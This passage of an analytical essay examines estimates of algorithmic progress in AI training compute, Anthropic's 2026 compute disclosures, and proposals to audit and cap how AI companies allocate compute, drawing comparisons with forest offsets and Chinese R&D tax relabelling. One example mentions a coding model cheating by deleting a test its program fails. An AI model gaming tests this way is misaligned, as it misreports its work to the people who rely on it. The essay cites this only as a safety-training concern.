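where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, on the assumption that models within a family differ in compute but share a recipe. They then used this slope to calculate b for other companies' models and measured how fast b rose among the most capable ones. With the average slope, 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

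The range around that figure is wide, mainly because k is uncertain.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A lower k means compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. Each family had only four models, so the estimate of how much of the whole industry's progress is algorithmic depends largely on twelve models from one company. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable ones, and found algorithmic progress of about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40.

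They left out distilled models, because counting only the student's compute would have credited the algorithm with the teacher's contribution.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from an AI safety research group, reported much faster progress of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. It drew a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A reply in a LessWrong discussion, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objected that the high figure depends on starting from models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers had apparently used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Those models are easy to catch up with, just as a forest project can easily beat a reference region that was losing trees unusually fast.

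The rise from threefold to sixfold to 60-fold doesn't show that progress sped up by that much, because the studies cover different years and use different performance measures and starting points.

### Gains that depend on scale and on the comparison

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate savings came to a factor of 21.7, including the saving from switching to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. When the researchers made all the changes at once, compute fell by a factor of only 7.9. A developer could therefore report each saving accurately and still let readers who multiply them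 overestimate the total almost threefold.

Even after they added other studies' estimates for the changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. They found most of the missing gain by checking how the results changed with compute. Reducible loss fell with a scaling exponent of α = 0.067 for an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, and α = 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute, so a single number can't describe it.

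Extending both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical for a notable model in 2023, and adding other improvements gave a total gain of about 3,360 times. That is within a factor of seven of the earlier estimate. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the shortcut formula, so the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude.

The researchers tested how the total gain would change if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger. With the curves held to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They were more worried about whether they had tuned the LSTM well enough than about the statistical fit. The fit's margin on each exponent was at most 0.001, but hardly anyone has studied how to scale an LSTM.

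The choice of comparison can matter more than the exponents. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year but never changes its algorithms. Compared with an LSTM, its compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with size. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at about two, a growth rate of zero. The developer could truthfully report either rate.

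*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence for this dependence on scale conclusive. That seems too strong for the size of the effect, given the range of 485 to 35,860, though the experiments support its direction. The paper also gives another possible reason for the pattern: researchers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute.

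### What Anthropic said about Claude

In December 2026 Anthropic made several statements about compute, some of which outsiders can check far more fully than others. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the pre-training loss of the company's models since 2023, in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

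The 10^26 statement is about runs that took place, so an auditor with Anthropic's logs could verify it. Outsiders can't repeat the check they made on DeepSeek-V3, because they can't download Claude and count its parameters. The word "most" also makes the statement hard to refute with evidence about any single model. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute than that without contradicting the statement.

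According to backslashN, a post on X clarified that the totals include post-training. It would also help to know whether they include the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train teacher models. The EU's rule would count generating the data but not training the teachers. If both were counted, a model just below 10^26 might be well above it.

The statement about public estimates is plausible but gives outsiders little to compare their estimates with, because Anthropic gave only an upper limit, not a total for each model. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, using 8-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. After the disclosure he halved the number of chips and changed his assumptions about number format, utilisation and tokens per parameter. Other combinations of assumptions would fit the limit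 equally well.

If public estimates of compute were too high by the same factor every year, studies of algorithmic progress would still get the growth rate right, because a constant factor cancels out. But if that factor has grown, the estimates most overstate the compute that recent models used to reach their scores, so algorithms improved faster than the studies found.

The claim that algorithms "dominated" is the hardest to check, because it depends on how capable the models would have been if only compute had grown, or only the algorithms had improved. If gains depend on scale, there is no single answer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new method is worth a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Say a company moves from the old method at 10^20 to the new one at 10^25. The final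 model is the same whichever change comes first, but the method contributes a factor of 4 if the company scales up first and only 1.1 if it changes the method first, with the extra compute getting credit for the rest.

The answer also depends on how one measures performance. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, reports the same pre-training loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. But their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Kaplan uses this difference to show what pre-training loss fails to capture about reinforcement learning. An outsider would also need each model's compute to work out how much of the gain came from better methods.

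Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Some algorithmic progress therefore came from compute that isn't counted in any released model's total. A company that had used less compute for experiments might never have found the better method.

The disclosure doesn't look like an attempt to avoid regulation. A low total could help a developer stay under the 10^26 thresholds in California's and New York's laws, but 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for thresholds of 10^25, which would cover more of its own models.

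### Paying for the missing run

The main difference between a compute saving and an offset is that the baseline for a compute saving can, in principle, be measured. Nobody can rerun ten years of a forest's history, but a developer that has kept its old code and data can train a model with the old recipe again.

In the earlier example, the old recipe would need about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match the new one. At the price DeepSeek assumed for V3's pre-training, about $5.3 million for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, that run would cost $51 million, compared with $16 million for the new model. A company would rarely spend three times as much to train a second model that performs the same, just to confirm a saving.

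The developer could instead run the old recipe part of the way. The table assumes that each run falls on the curve for α = 0.05, and that the developer is still unsure whether the exponent beyond that point is 0.045 or 0.055.

| Largest run with the old recipe (FLOP) | Cost of that run | Range for the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $0.16 million | 1.9 to 6.0 times |
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 2.3 to 4.6 times |
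| 10^25 | $16 million | 2.8 to 3.6 times |
| 3.2 × 10^25 | $51 million | 3.2 times |

A run at 10^24 would use a tenth as much compute as the new model and remove more than two-fifths of the uncertainty. In practice it would probably remove more, because a longer run also gives a better estimate of the exponent.

Davidson describes another way to economize, which is to train the new recipe at the old scale. In another of his invented examples, a company used 10^25 FLOP for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the 2025 scaling curve, the old recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, a gain of about 3.3. If the company instead trains the 2026 recipe with 10^25 FLOP, the old recipe might need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain is 2.5 and the extrapolation is much shorter. Both figures are valid, but the first measures how much compute the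 company saved on the model it built, and the second measures how much better its methods would have been without extra chips. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first calculation.

Whoever reruns the old recipe also has to tune it fairly. Researchers long thought that SGD, an older training algorithm, was much worse than its successor, Adam, for transformers, but the gap turned out to be small with carefully chosen settings. A developer that spends months tuning its new method and an afternoon on the old one will report an inflated saving, even if it measures every loss correctly. This is like damaging the control site in a forest offset project. With compute, a sceptic who has the recipe can at least tune the old method properly and publish a better baseline.

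### What small runs can settle

Developers do run small comparisons all the time to choose a training recipe before committing to a large run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of them took no more compute than training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Only some of the papers also include a large-scale test of their method, which often takes far more compute.

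This hardly matters for some innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training to test, and several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently. These produce an identical model, so a developer can run both versions briefly on enough chips and compare their speed. The saving is in chip-hours rather than FLOP, and measuring it doesn't require extrapolating a loss curve.

Small runs also seem fairly reliable for measuring the compute saved by routine changes to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern version with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and the two had almost the same scaling exponent, 0.093 and 0.089. Their curves are therefore nearly parallel, so a saving at small scale should roughly persist at larger ones.

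Small-scale tests are least reliable for new architectures, where the gains can be largest. A method that does slightly worse in a small test might do better at a thousand times the compute, and a developer who trusted the test would never find out. Even for proven methods, small tests can greatly underestimate the gain. In the LSTM comparison, the transformer's measured advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times within the range of the experiments.

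The field has already followed one mistaken extrapolation. In 2020 Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and colleagues published scaling laws for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 the Chinchilla study, which used larger models, found that this advice gave too little to data. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the 2020 models and to parameters left out of their count. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 budgets a developer following the old advice would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following the Chinchilla recommendation. The two recommendations had given much closer results at the scale of the original experiments.

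## Sorting a company's chip-hours by purpose: the 2026 disclosure proposals

A claim about compute saved often depends on a training run that nobody carried out, whereas a report of how a company divided its chips last month covers only computing that took place. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and several outside researchers proposed that AI developers publish such a breakdown, showing how much of their computing goes to research, customers and safety work. The breakdown would include experiments, which a single model's total usually leaves out and which seem to use far more computing than final training runs.

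Much of the interest comes from people who want to slow AI development, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If companies agreed to use less compute for making models more capable, their rivals would want evidence that they had done so.

### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The compute figures are for 13 to 20 July. Safety research used about 6% of the compute that went to AI research and development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the research that AI led, the safety share was about 12%.

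Anthropic considers these figures conservative. It did not count work that improved both safety and capabilities as safety research, and it left out the compute for its safety classifiers. It also warned that a share of compute is a poor measure of effort, since safety research often needs less computing than training a leading model.

A safety share of 6% is not very flattering, and Anthropic had no legal minimum to meet, so it probably had little reason to distort the number. But the sample covers only one week, and a large training run that started or finished that week could have changed the share a good deal.

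The incentives would change if a rule depended on the figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. A company that had to reserve 10% of its research compute for safety could meet the target by running the same safety test more often. The extra chip-hours would be real and correctly labelled but might achieve very little.

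In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But verifying how a company divides its compute by purpose takes more than counting chips. In a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, 박정환 (2026) writes that the company must publish its category definitions with the figures, and that someone must rerun its classifier on a random sample of the workloads. A rerun could show whether the company applied its definitions consistently, but not whether the definitions were good.

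### Logging every workload

A more detailed proposal came in November from two members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of every workload, with the chip-hours it used, who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. For a research job, the database would also include the code, the data, and links to any AI agent that started the job.

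The company would convert its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, because newer chips do more work in an hour. AI classifiers and human reviewers would decide which workloads improved capabilities, and the company would estimate how much of its compute sat idle. It would publish each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

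The table shows Dean and Larsen's two invented examples, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has slowed down. The 1% in the second column is the difference between two figures they give.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
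| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first column, the 4% for other research is about 6% of all research compute, close to Anthropic's figure. A company could report either percentage for the same work, so a reader needs to know which total the percentage is based on.

In a blog post under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the capabilities share at 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing development would need this kind of disclosure, because a company could otherwise break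 the rules on unmonitored chips.

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI models internally to support any of this. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, and they allow non-capabilities research to have "minimal" effects on capabilities. That test is looser than requiring no effects, so a company could classify a lot of work with small effects as non-capabilities research.

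The second row of the table shows that the label can change after the computing is done. Suppose a chatbot answers a customer's question in March, and in June the company decides to train its next model on the conversation. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the June decision turns part of the chip's work in March into capabilities compute, even though the chip would have done the same operations without that decision.

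### Why the shares must add up

The number of chips and the hours in the period limit what a company can report:

capabilities + other research + safeguards + customers + idle = chips × hours

A company with 100,000 chips has to account for 33.6 million chip-hours over two weeks. To report a million fewer hours of capabilities research, it has to report a million more of something else. An auditor could compare extra customer hours with billing records, and extra idle hours with the electricity the chips drew. The company could probably move the hours most easily to other kinds of research, because it would only have to describe the work differently.

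Forest offsets have no such constraint. A developer who raises one project's baseline doesn't have to lower another's, so the projects in a province could together claim to have prevented more deforestation than anyone had expected there. Verra's newer method comes closer because it divides a single total among the projects, but that total is still a forecast.

Outsiders can also estimate a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* does this for five large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Spending gives another rough check. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that went on chips at $2 an hour, it would pay for about 5 billion chip-hours, or roughly 2.3 million chips running all quarter. The real price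 may be quite different, but a company that disclosed only a tenth of that total would need to explain the difference.

### One workload, three reports

Suppose the company with 100,000 chips uses 80% of its compute for customers, safeguards and idle reserves. The other 20% goes to research: 13% purely to capabilities, 3% purely to safety, and 4% to training a coding model not to cheat, for example by deleting a test that its program fails. This training uses 1.34 million chip-hours. Safety researchers worry about such cheating, but training a model not to do it also makes the model a better programmer.

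| Label for the mixed workload | Capabilities share of all compute | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 17% | 15% |
| Half each | 15% | 25% |
| Safety | 13% | 35% |

The company is above the proposed 15% cap in the first row, exactly at it in the second and below it in the third. Its safety share more than doubles between the first row and the third. The logs are identical in all three cases and the shares always add up to 100%, so no one can tell from the total which label is right.

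Dean and Larsen's definition and Anthropic's decision not to count mixed work as safety research both require the first row. A strict rule therefore settles this case if everyone agrees that the workload is mixed. But a company just above the cap would have good reason to describe the workload as safety work with no useful side effects.

An auditor could test that description by comparing the model's coding scores before and after the training. Research that produces an idea instead of a model would be much harder to audit. If a safety team's study of how models represent information helps another team design a better model a year later, the auditor would have to know whether the second team would have found the idea anyway.

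Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to avoid such questions. They want categories that experts can apply consistently even if those experts disagree about how useful the work was, and they would rather count harmless work as "capabilities" than miss work that speeds up AI. They point out that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does. They propose exemptions so that companies can use compute for safety and for customers, but would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work or product development if those categories proved too hard to judge.

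This makes the label more like the EU's list of exempt computation, which an auditor can apply without measuring each activity's effect. But useful safety work with side benefits then counts against the cap, so a company might do less of it.

Whether fixed shares are a good policy also depends partly on how much safety work overlaps with capabilities work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities. The amount of overlap is an assumption in the model, but a regulator would have to estimate it from the company's descriptions of its projects.

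Even if everyone agreed on the labels, the company might be able to lower its capabilities share by counting more compute in the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is unclear whether a developer's compute should include chips that cloud partners such as Amazon and Google use to serve its models. If partners used 20 units of compute on top of the company's own 100, including them would lower a capabilities share of 17% to about 14%, which would put the company under the cap without any change to its research.

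### What an auditor could judge

Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of the compute it reported as non-capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. So the sample would probably include a large mixed workload like the one above. But readers would have to recognise it as mixed from the description, and the company has an interest in how that description reads.

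Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor measures such as the compute shares, verify safety practices and report incidents. A recent study by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic gives some idea of how much the public might learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

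Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Descriptions of research projects could easily contain the same kind of information, so keeping them secret conflicts with letting outsiders judge what the work was for. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an auditor who sees everything may not reach a clear answer.

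Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then, but this is a forecast, not an audit result. If they mean 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could really be using 21%. That would still be far below the 66% in the full-speed example, so the audit could confirm a large slowdown. It would be much less useful for checking a safety share of 4%.

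### Chinese firms that relabelled expenses as research

Tax authorities have long had to decide whether an expense was really for research. Since 2008, firms that qualify for China's InnoCom programme have paid 15% tax on their profits instead of the standard 25%. To qualify, large firms must spend at least 3% of sales on research and development, medium ones 4% and small ones 6%, and all must pass a special audit.

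*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used confidential tax returns to study how firms responded to the tax cut. Many reported research spending at or just above the threshold. To check that the tax cut was responsible, the paper looked at a group of firms that the programme had not affected before 2008. It estimated that by 2011 the programme had raised reported research spending by 25% at large firms, 17% at medium ones and 10% at small ones.

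Some of the increase was ordinary spending relabeled as research. Chinese accounting rules treat research as part of administrative expenses, alongside general management costs. Suppose a firm with sales of 300 million yuan spends 7 million on research and 30 million on other administration. It needs 9 million of research to qualify, so it reclassifies 2 million of managers' salaries as research. Every payment is real, and its administrative expenses still total 37 million.

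Chen and colleagues found evidence of this kind of relabelling. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds where reported research jumped. They then built a model in which firms could either do more research or relabel other expenses, and fitted it to the tax data. They estimate that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research spending on average. The exact figure depends on the model, but the drop in other expenses is visible without it.

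The firms probably couldn't invent many expenses, because the tax authority had invoice records from the businesses they dealt with. But the invoices didn't stop firms from moving real expenses into a more useful category. A cloud company's bills likewise wouldn't stop a customer from reporting real chip-hours under a more useful purpose.

The 24.2% can't be applied directly to AI companies. A company facing a cap would want to report less capabilities research, not more. Its auditor might also see the code behind each job, which shows much more than an expense category does. Still, the Chinese result is a reason to be cautious about an error as low as 6%, since firms relabelled a lot even though they had to pass an audit.

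Chen and colleagues detected relabelling by comparing many firms around the same thresholds, though they note that it may be hard to identify in a single audit. The same statistical test would be of little use for compute shares, because only a few AI companies would publish them. But a few companies are easier to watch closely. Chen and colleagues argue that concentrating enforcement on fewer firms makes relabelling more costly, and an auditor with five or ten companies to check could spend time questioning the engineers who ran the largest jobs.

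Regulators could also write a rule that depends less on purpose. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on compute for AI R&D with a delay of some months before a company may use a new model for AI research. If the delay applied to customers as well, an auditor would mostly need the logs showing which model ran and when. They still consider a cap about as good as a delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.
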